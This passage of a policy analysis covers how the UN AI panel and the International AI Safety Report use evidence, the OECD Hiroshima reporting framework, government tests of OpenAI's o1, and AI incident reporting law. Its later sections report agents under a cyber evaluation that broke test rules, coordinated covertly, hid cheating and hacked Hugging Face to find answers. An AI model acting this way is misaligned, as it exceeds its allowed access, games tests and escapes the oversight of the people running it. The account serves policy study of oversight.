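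The Panel also overlooked the Network's work on languages, though few if any institute results seem more relevant to the Panel's interests. The Panel cites two conference papers to support its statement that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Network's joint exercise of early 2025 had tested safeguards in ten languages, with human reviewers from several governments.

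### One result in two reports

The third paper with British authors is the best one to follow, because the Panel repeats its main figures. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far people's opinions moved. Training a model further for persuasion (post-training) made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions (prompting) made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual or using a larger model had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

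The Panel says that post-training can increase persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and that prompting "can add a further 27%". The figures are right, but the word "further" changes their meaning, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave a separate maximum for each method. A reader could conclude that a developer who used both would gain 92 percent, which is the two increases compounded.

The sentence also leaves out the starting point, although both figures are relative increases. If a conversation normally moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 percent increase would bring that to about 12. This would still matter in a close election, but readers may take "51 percent more persuasive" to mean that half the electorate changed its mind.

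The Panel introduces its discussion by warning that AI gives actors a powerful means of "personalized, real-time and adaptive persuasion", but the study it then cites found personalisation to be one of the weaker influences. A government that read only the Panel's report might focus on restricting the use of personal data in political messages, whereas the study suggests looking first at how developers train and instruct their models. The Panel does mention the loss of accuracy, as a possible trade-off, in a separate discussion of elections.

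Bengio and colleagues treat the same subject more cautiously in the Safety Report's summary. They write that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and that the real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. This gives readers some sense of proportion, but it includes no figures and doesn't indicate which methods matter. The report's writers could have asked Hackenburg and his co-author Helen Margetts about the study directly, since he was an informal reviewer of the report and she was a senior adviser.

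The Safety Report's first chapter, on what AI can do now and may do by 2030, introduces 281 sources. Only one was published in a safety institute's name, and it is the British institute's 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, not a set of results. At least one research paper in the chapter, on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, has authors from the same institute. Institutes concentrate on dangerous abilities, so their results are more relevant to the report's later chapters on risks and safeguards. Even so, the first chapter uses far more company sources. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside each source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one, and 92 of the 281 have an asterisk. Many of these merely identify a company's model.

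The asterisk is useful, but the Panel's reference list lacks one. Neither report has a similar mark for government institutes. Adding one would take little work and would show readers how much of the evidence came from public testing.

### Britain's share of the evidence

The British institute provides nine of the 14 people in the Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila provides the other five. The British government also owns the copyright and published the report under one of its document numbers. A secretariat that arranges meetings, circulates drafts and handles comments could unintentionally steer writers towards its employer's work, because they would hear more about that work than about a test in Seoul or Nairobi.

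The evidence does not strongly suggest that the Safety Report's secretariat biases it towards the British institute. The report's writers control its content, and in the first chapter they made little use of documents in the institute's name. A UN office coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so if the Safety Report's secretariat were the main reason for British prominence, one would expect the Panel's list to be more varied. Yet all three papers in that list with recognisable institute authors involve the British institute. Three papers are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the British institute is prominent mainly because it publishes a lot of research in the form that scientists usually cite.

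That leads to a different kind of bias, which a new secretariat would not fix. The persuasion study had only British participants. People in countries with other languages, media and levels of trust in politicians may respond differently to the same chatbot, but the Panel repeats the result without mentioning where the participants lived. Elsewhere, the Panel warns that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. It suggests that creating more national and regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators could help. Creating new institutes would take years. In the meantime, existing institutes could repeat one another's studies on their own populations, which would be cheaper than designing new studies.

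Smaller institutes might also benefit from publishing their findings as papers with named authors, a full method and a permanent web address, because scientists look for papers of this kind. A panel with a few months to write its report may miss findings that an institute announces in a blog post.

### What reaches governments, and when

Most of the delay comes before and after the final weeks of preparing a report. The Panel cites a news story from 1 June 2026 in a report published on 1 July, and the Safety Report appeared about two months after its evidence deadline. Hackenburg and colleagues first posted their persuasion study in July 2025, a journal published it that December, and the Panel presented it to governments a year after it was first posted.

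Evidence from the end of November 2025, the latest that the Safety Report would normally use, was seven months old when governments met in Geneva. That is a long time for measurements of fast-moving abilities. At the Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete would have at least doubled by then, and possibly more than tripled. The same delay does much less harm to a finding about how to run a test, which is one reason the Network's methodological work could be valuable to the reports even when the models it tested are out of date.

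Many officials will read only the summaries, which contain no references. The Panel's summary attributes the figure on software tasks to "one study". In the Safety Report's summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77 percent of the software vulnerabilities in "one competition", without naming it. Officials can look up the sources in the full text. But delegations that had only the Panel's summary in their own language could not easily tell whether a finding came from a government, a university or the company that sells the model.

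In its account of its work, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes no formal channel from the safety institutes. It mentions the Network once, in a list of forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". AISI's reports on the Network's February and July 2026 meetings do not mention the Panel. The Panel does plan structured consultations with the scientific community, and institutes could presumably take part.

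For now, the connection depends on individuals. Besides Bengio and the two senior advisers who sit on both bodies, the Safety Report's list of authors includes Balaraman Ravindran, a Panel member from India, and Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat. They know the Safety Report well and can point their colleagues to published tests, but they have no authority to obtain unpublished ones.

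A formal channel would solve part of the problem. An institute could send the Panel a list of its published tests every few months, with the method, uncertainty and date of each, so the Panel would be unlikely to miss something like the ten-language exercise. Confidential results are much harder to share. The Panel's members include nationals of China, Russia and the United States, and the American or British institute is unlikely to show such a group the details of a model's ability to attack computer networks. A developer that had granted access in confidence would probably object if the institute did.

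## What companies report and what governments test

A safety institute can measure what a model does, but to learn who inside the company has the power to delay a release, or what staff do when something goes wrong afterwards, governments mostly have to ask the company. The G7 and the OECD ask through the Reporting Framework, and the OECD publishes the answers. In principle, a reader could combine these answers with the institutes' test results and learn more about a developer than from either alone.

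### From the code of conduct to the questionnaire

The G7 code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including assessing risks throughout a system's life, watching for misuse after release, investing in security and labelling AI-generated content. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to report, sets out all 11. The code has no procedure for checking whether companies that support it take any of these actions.

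G7 ministers asked the OECD for such a procedure at their March 2024 meeting in Trento, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire with a task force of 17 organisations. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), lists the members, who included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. So some companies helped to write the questions they would later answer. This probably made the questions easier to answer, and may be one reason so few of them ask for figures.

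Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024. The officials in charge were already worried about adding to companies' paperwork. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they planned to map existing AI reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible".

The version that opened in February 2025 had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the full text and links each section to particular actions in the code.

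| Section | Questions | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests before release and uses outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | What it does with test results; privacy; protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Public documents on what its systems can and cannot do; sources of training data |
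| Governance and incident management | 8 | Responsibility for risk, staff training, handling of incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; watermarks and labels |
| Research and investment | 4 | Safety research; social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Social benefits, digital literacy, UN development goals |

Only one question offers a simple choice of yes or no. For the rest, organisations write as much or as little as they like.

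### Who may report and what the OECD checks

An organisation can report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that this rule shut out organisations from 13 countries in the Hiroshima Process's own Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The rule was unclear for three of the 13, which are EU members. Kenya's government helps to write the Network's guidance on testing models and supports the spirit of the code of conduct, but a Kenyan AI company could not report under that code.

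The OECD checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It does not assess whether the answers are true; the organisation vouches for that by ticking a box on the form. A company can therefore pass the check by answering each question with one vague sentence.

According to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), the OECD is open that listing an organisation under the framework's brand does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code. A casual reader could still assume that the OECD has approved a report on an OECD website.

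The OECD has decent reasons for not checking companies' answers. It would need technical staff and access to confidential material, and companies that report voluntarily can stop if the process becomes unpleasant. Ema and colleagues suggest leaving quality assurance and external audits to separate mechanisms. The safety institutes are the obvious candidates for checking claims about the most capable models.

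### The first reports

The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025 and lists those organisations in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Another report soon followed, and the OECD's analysis that September, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covers those 20. The OECD now describes the analysis on its website as covering 25 reports, but the last five came in later.

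The participants included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several Japanese telecommunications companies, some very small consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. Of the 25 organisations on the ministry's list of May 2026, nine were from Japan and seven from the United States. None were from Britain, France or Italy, although all three governments had agreed the code as members of the G7.

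The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes a range of risk assessment practices. Many organisations reported red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, while others looked at particular applications. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts, which the public can't read.

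Developers gave very different amounts of detail on outside testing. OpenAI gave one of the more concrete answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Before releasing GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to versions of the model at different stages of training. The answer does not include the number of serious problems they found.

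Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost no detail on testing. In the first section, seven of the eight answers refer readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, and the eighth is "yes". A company that already publishes the information has little reason to repeat it, so this isn't necessarily evasive. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, and a reader who follows the references in late 2026 may not find what the company said in April 2025. Readers who want to compare Anthropic with OpenAI also have to look outside the reporting framework, which was supposed to make that comparison easy.

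### Comparability, awareness and incentives

The most thorough outside assessment is the January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They read the 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and staff of major companies. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey results don't represent the AI industry or the public.

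Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. The study is still fairly critical of large developers, so these ties don't seem to have softened its findings much.

The reports differed even in what they described. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten covered both these practices and specific models, and one concentrated on a single model. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Few included measurements such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. Readers usually can't tell from these reports whether one company tests more thoroughly than another.

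They also noticed that foundation model developers, who face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms. Some relied on their own published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice, partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

Awareness was limited even among people who follow AI policy. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The survey went out through professional networks for AI policy, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower. Low awareness is a problem for a scheme that relies on reputation, because customers who have never heard of the reports can't reward a company for submitting one.

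The incentives to report are weak for other reasons too. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had submitted a report. Meta, which helped to develop the questionnaire, was still missing from the ministry's list in May 2026. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders can't see that its practices are better than its competitors', while a company with poor practices has a reason to resist any change that would reveal the difference. They suggest that governments and large customers take reports into account when they buy AI systems or choose partners.

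The companies don't want to be ranked. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 participants, then presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where some of those present objected strongly. They argued that a simple score would discourage participation. Ema and colleagues add that companies would start writing their reports to get a better score. Both could well happen, but without any comparison, a company's main reward for an honest and detailed report is its own satisfaction.

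Many interviewees said that preparing the report had made departments talk to one another and clarified who was responsible for what. A company could get these benefits by filling in the questionnaire, even if it never shared its answers.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026 and fixed several of these problems. According to the OECD (2026), the new form distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy AI systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents and links to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. According to the Japanese ministry's guide, the form keeps its seven sections but some questions have changed, and organisations now choose from set answers as well as writing their own.

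Predefined answers should make it easier to compare organisations in the same year. Comparing a company's 2025 report with its 2026 report will be harder, because the questions and format have changed. Making that comparison harder once is reasonable, but doing so at every revision would not be.

The change of audience is more significant. The new version has "a particular focus on small and medium enterprises", and the OECD wants to extend the framework beyond large model developers. At the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the OECD's list of pledges. They may have reported since without making a pledge, but a framework for "advanced" AI that lost two of the leading developers and gained fifty deployers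 would be less useful to anyone interested in frontier risks.

The wider membership makes sense for other purposes. Most harm from AI in areas such as recruitment or customer service depends on how a company uses a system, which safety institutes are unlikely to test. A small firm may also learn from how a larger one handles the same risk.

By October, 31 organisations had reported, so at least 26 of the 57 that had pledged to report had not yet done so. Organisations had to submit by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next analysis, which does not seem to have come out by early December. The first analysis came out about five months after the first deadline. At the same pace, the second would come out in February 2027.

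Political support has been uneven. The texts G7 leaders issued at their 2026 Évian summit did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Their digital ministers referred to the Reporting Framework in October, so the G7 hasn't abandoned it. But companies report partly to please governments, and they are less likely to continue if heads of government appear to have lost interest.

### OpenAI's report and the tests of o1

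Readers can compare OpenAI's 2025 report with government tests because the American and British institutes published results on one of the models it mentions. OpenAI wrote in its answer on testing that it had worked with the two institutes and with private laboratories "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". It reported their findings in its system cards (the documents it publishes about its models) "where possible and relevant", and gave the model o1 as an example.

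NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* confirms the claim that the institutes had tested OpenAI's models. Before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, both institutes had access to it for a limited period and shared their findings with the company. They compared o1 with four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published an overview and a technical report on 18 December.

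| Tests of o1 | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US institute) | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK institute) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score (US institute) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK institute) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks (UK institute) | 57% | 58% |

On four of the five measures, o1 did no better than an existing model. On the first, it solved 18 challenges, compared with 14 for an existing model, and the new successes were in cryptography. The institutes called the findings preliminary. The version they received had trouble using software tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. The American institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions about biology research. The British institute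 did not publish its results on biology.

OpenAI's answer on testing includes none of this. The answer links to the o1 system card, in which OpenAI mentions the two institutes' evaluations but describes them as "not included in this report". Readers would have to look elsewhere for what the two governments found. The findings OpenAI gives as examples come from two private laboratories, Apollo and METR.

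"Validation" also overstates what these tests did. The institutes measured some of o1's abilities in three areas. In their overview, they did not judge whether OpenAI had rated the risks correctly or whether its safeguards were good enough. A reader of only the company's report could easily think that two governments had approved the model.

OpenAI's report explains that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. It also describes how test results feed into decisions about retraining or delaying a model. The institutes could tell governments how well o1 solved cybersecurity challenges, but their tests could not show what OpenAI would do if a later model solved nearly all of them.

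The Reporting Framework describes an organisation, while the test results describe one version of one model, so the two sources don't duplicate each other. A government could use them together by checking a company's stated policy against what testers found. At present they look more like separate work than a division of labour, because readers have to connect the two themselves.

Timing makes this harder, because the OECD asks for one report a year while developers release models and fix problems throughout the year. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found security flaws in its products in the months after it submitted its report, which OpenAI then fixed. That is better evidence of useful outside testing than anything in the April answer, but an annual report can only include it a year late.

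The people who do the two kinds of work have some contact with each other. Members of Japan's AI Safety Institute attended the Tokyo meeting on the reports in June 2025. An institute could also use the reports to decide what to test, for example by trying to break a safeguard that a company says is effective. This would be easier if companies described their safeguards precisely enough for somebody to prove their claims wrong.

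### A common reference or more paperwork

Supporters hope that the Reporting Framework will reduce the number of different disclosures companies must make. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's science and technology director, argued that voluntary reporting can provide "common reference points" and reduce regulatory fragmentation (OECD, 2025). Amanda Craig of Microsoft thought the framework could streamline reporting. Some of the staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed hoped it would be linked to national laws, so that they could prepare one set of information for several governments.

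The idea is plausible because, as Inside Global Tech points out, the OECD's AI principles influenced both the Hiroshima code and many legislative proposals, including the EU's AI Act. A regulator who needs questions about risk management could therefore take most of them from the framework, which would save time in a country with few AI specialists.

So far, binding law seems to shape what companies report to the OECD more than the voluntary framework shapes national rules. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted how often companies cited EU legislation as a basis for their approach to governing AI. These companies are describing what they already do to comply with the law. Their reports still give governments elsewhere a useful summary, but they don't show that a voluntary framework is bringing national rules together.

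Some evidence supports the objection that companies are filling in another form that nobody checks. Several of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed found the first questionnaire too long and repetitive. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published answers to its own questionnaire. OpenAI's answer on outside testing was almost word for word the one it had given the OECD three months earlier, with another laboratory and a newer model added.

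Copying an answer takes OpenAI very little effort, though. Firms that have never written these things down have more work to do. Several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate their departments, and Bogen and colleagues found that small firms often lacked the staff or the policy knowledge to handle the process. Version 2.0 should reduce the work for these firms. Whether reporting is worth the effort depends on who uses the results, and there is little evidence yet that regulators or customers do.

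The framework in its present form also can't replace a legal filing. The OECD states in the disclaimer to version 2.0 that participation does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. A company subject to a disclosure law must therefore prepare its legal filing as well as its Hiroshima report. The two could describe the same practices in much the same words, in which case a government that read both would learn little from the second.

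A government that only wants companies to describe their practices in public could accept a Hiroshima report, which would reduce work for everyone. To check whether the description is true, it needs powers that the OECD doesn't have, such as the right to demand documents and punish false statements. The sensible compromise is for regulators to use the framework's questions and definitions but keep their own enforcement powers. Companies could then write one description for several countries, and each regulator could still check it.

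The framework could separate tested claims from untested ones more clearly. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts of a report have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. The OECD could ask the same about government tests. A developer would list each model that a safety institute had examined, with the date, the subjects covered and a link to any published results. If the results were secret, the developer could still say that a test had taken place, provided the institute agreed. The OECD would only need to check that the links worked, as it already does, without judging the results.

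The OECD could put this question only to companies that develop frontier models, since version 2.0 already gives different questions to different kinds of organisation. The question would be pointless for most participants, because no safety institute will test, for example, a school's use of AI.

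## Who records AI incidents and who investigates them

A yearly report can explain how a company plans to deal with accidents, but governments also need to know when one happens. People tend to use "incident reporting" to mean four tasks: counting incidents to see which harms are common or growing, receiving the reports that companies must file by law, investigating causes, and warning others who could have the same problem.

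Counting AI incidents requires stable definitions, but it doesn't have to be done quickly. Mandatory reporting requires a law. Investigators need access to a company's records and staff, and enough independence to publish findings the company dislikes. Warnings need to be fast, and can go out before anyone knows the cause of an incident.

| Task | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Counting | The OECD, from news coverage worldwide |
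| Receiving mandatory reports | The EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Investigating causes | Mostly the company concerned and outsiders it invites in |
| Warning others | Whoever finds the problem |

### The OECD's count

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm, much like near misses in aviation. Hazards are worth recording because people can learn the same lessons from them without anyone being harmed.

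The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to collect news articles, group those about the same event, and label each event an incident or a hazard. Each entry also includes a software-written reason for the label and details such as the system's task and how much control people had over it. The monitor classed one content-suggestion function as an incident because it had processed personal data without consent, so a breach of privacy rights can count even without injury or financial loss. Its listings for November 2026 also include a story about Chinese AI projects that depend on Nvidia chips, which few people would call an accident.

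Counting incidents from news reports costs little and needs nobody's cooperation, but it misses whatever journalists miss, and the totals depend on how much they cover. Suppose two countries each have 100 incidents in a year, and the press reports 60 in one and 10 in the other. The monitor will show six times as many in the first country. If journalists there lose interest and report only 30 the following year, the count will halve even though nothing has become safer. The monitor is therefore better for discovering what kinds of harm occur than for measuring how often they occur.

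The biggest gap in incident records is events inside AI companies. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms others than one that stays within their own systems. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. This would work only if all the collectors recorded the same facts in the same way, and the OECD has written a format for that purpose. GPAI approved the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) in December 2024. The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, which should help officials identify high-risk systems and assess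 the effects on people and the environment. The OECD lists the framework as non-binding, and countries may adapt their response to their own laws.

### What companies must report

The G7 code of conduct asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents responsibly, including to governments. It sets no deadline and names no office to receive the reports. The Reporting Framework asks companies how they handle incidents but does not ask for a list of them. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, incident sharing was one of the main subjects of their AI discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those talks do not seem to have produced a shared system.

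Binding duties exist only in national, state and EU law.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days; less for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
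| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

The EU has the clearest link to the OECD's work. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU has since deferred the obligations for these systems by 16 months. The guidance doesn't cover the separate duty for general-purpose models, which matters more for frontier risks. The Commission issued its own reporting template for these models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

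California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

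The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

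California does not publish the incident reports. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. The summary may help lawmakers decide whether to change the law, but it will be too late and too vague to warn other companies, and a foreign government would learn from it only that an incident had occurred in California.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

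In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when they reached the internet, against the test's rules, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did this without being told to, expecting to find the test's answers there. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model, and also on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

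| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue | Monitoring alert |
| 16 July | The public learned that an unknown AI system had broken into Hugging Face | The victim's announcement |
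| 20 July | OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents and told Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July, then contact between the companies |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |
| 21 September | The UN Panel published its assessment | Thematic brief |

Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI, the company whose agents caused it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. It also advised users to replace their access credentials, which was the first public warning about the breach. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not seem to know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face made the breach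 public.

All of this went through ordinary cybersecurity channels, which worked fairly well for software flaws. On 6 July, after agents had disrupted one of its internal systems, OpenAI reported the flaw they had used to the software's maker, as security teams routinely do. No comparable routine existed for telling outsiders that agents were coordinating with one another and ignoring the limits of their tests. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

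No safety institute appears to have investigated the breach, although one had tested the relevant ability. In its announcement of the breach, OpenAI (2026) cited an AISI evaluation which had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. A spokesperson later said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Those authorities could include a safety institute, but OpenAI's account of its initial response names several outside partners and no institute.

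The event had far more press coverage than most that the OECD's monitor picks up, so the monitor should have an entry for it. That entry could not have appeared before Hugging Face's announcement, so it could add to the statistics but not alert anyone to the event. An entry based on the first few days of news would also have had to leave out who was responsible.

### Why no law required a report

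Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had hidden some of their cheating, which resembles the fourth kind of incident on California's list, but the law excludes what happens within an evaluation.

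That exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke deception to see whether a model is capable of it, and reporting every successful test to the state would bury the important reports. But the rule fails when a test has effects outside the test environment. California could keep the exclusion but require a report whenever a model under test reaches somebody else's systems. OpenAI now wants the law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, although it opposed an earlier, stricter bill.

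European law has a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and requires reports of serious incidents only for models already on it. This is persuasive for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part in the intrusion. If that model was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could at least argue that a report was due. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the matter through guidance, the code of practice for these models or a dedicated reporting mechanism.

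Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude more generally in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments need better rules for sharing such information. Shorter deadlines alone would not have made much difference. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Counted from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

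Starting the 15-day reporting period earlier would have mattered more. If a law had started it on 26 May, when the OpenAI team saw agents break their restrictions, the report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. The official who received it might have done nothing. But OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and a duty to describe those signals to an outsider would have forced somebody senior to look at them. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

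The EU's channel has worked at least once. OpenAI used it to report a separate case in which its agents had taken over a German website, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Even a well-designed reporting duty depends on somebody noticing the incident, and in this case outside researchers discovered it, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

### Who investigated the breach

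Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from OpenAI or from people it invited in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the main outside investigation with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces the investigators' description of their access. They say that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and that, apart from the redactions they noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

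According to Mission Local, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board and about 700 had joined an attack. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

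The restrictions leave out the questions a public investigator would probably ask first: why responders let the evaluation continue on 27 June, who knew what by then, and whether anyone had the authority to stop it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the decision, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders have no independent account to compare with the company's.

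Several authorities with legal powers have started asking questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI about how it secures and monitors its tests. However, Mission Local reported that members of Congress who demanded key records got little. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act, and they went to many companies that had not disclosed incidents.

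Most of these inquiries are about whether somebody broke the law or needs tighter supervision, not about what caused the incident. In aviation, accident investigators look for causes and don't assign blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors or courts deal with liability separately. Küsters points out that independent aviation investigators also cover test flights, the closest equivalent to OpenAI's evaluation. Neither the EU nor the United States has investigators like these for AI.

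### The UN Panel's use of the case

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief ten weeks after the intrusion ended. The Panel says the brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel cannot demand documents or interview a company's staff, so its account has the same gaps as its sources, including those caused by the restrictions OpenAI had placed on METR and Redwood.

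The brief is still useful because it gave every UN member state the same account of an event that only two companies and a few American and European authorities had dealt with until then. It also connects the case to other research on agents whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions. It finds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which is directly relevant to incident reporting. If eight companies each kept one odd test result private, each could reasonably dismiss its own as a fluke, but someone who saw all eight would not.

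The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such risks, but it made no recommendations and left governments to choose. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said in its press release that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already offer working methods, such as reporting incidents, letting outsiders examine them and using several safeguards at once. Lu warned that these methods may fall short as AI agents become more capable.

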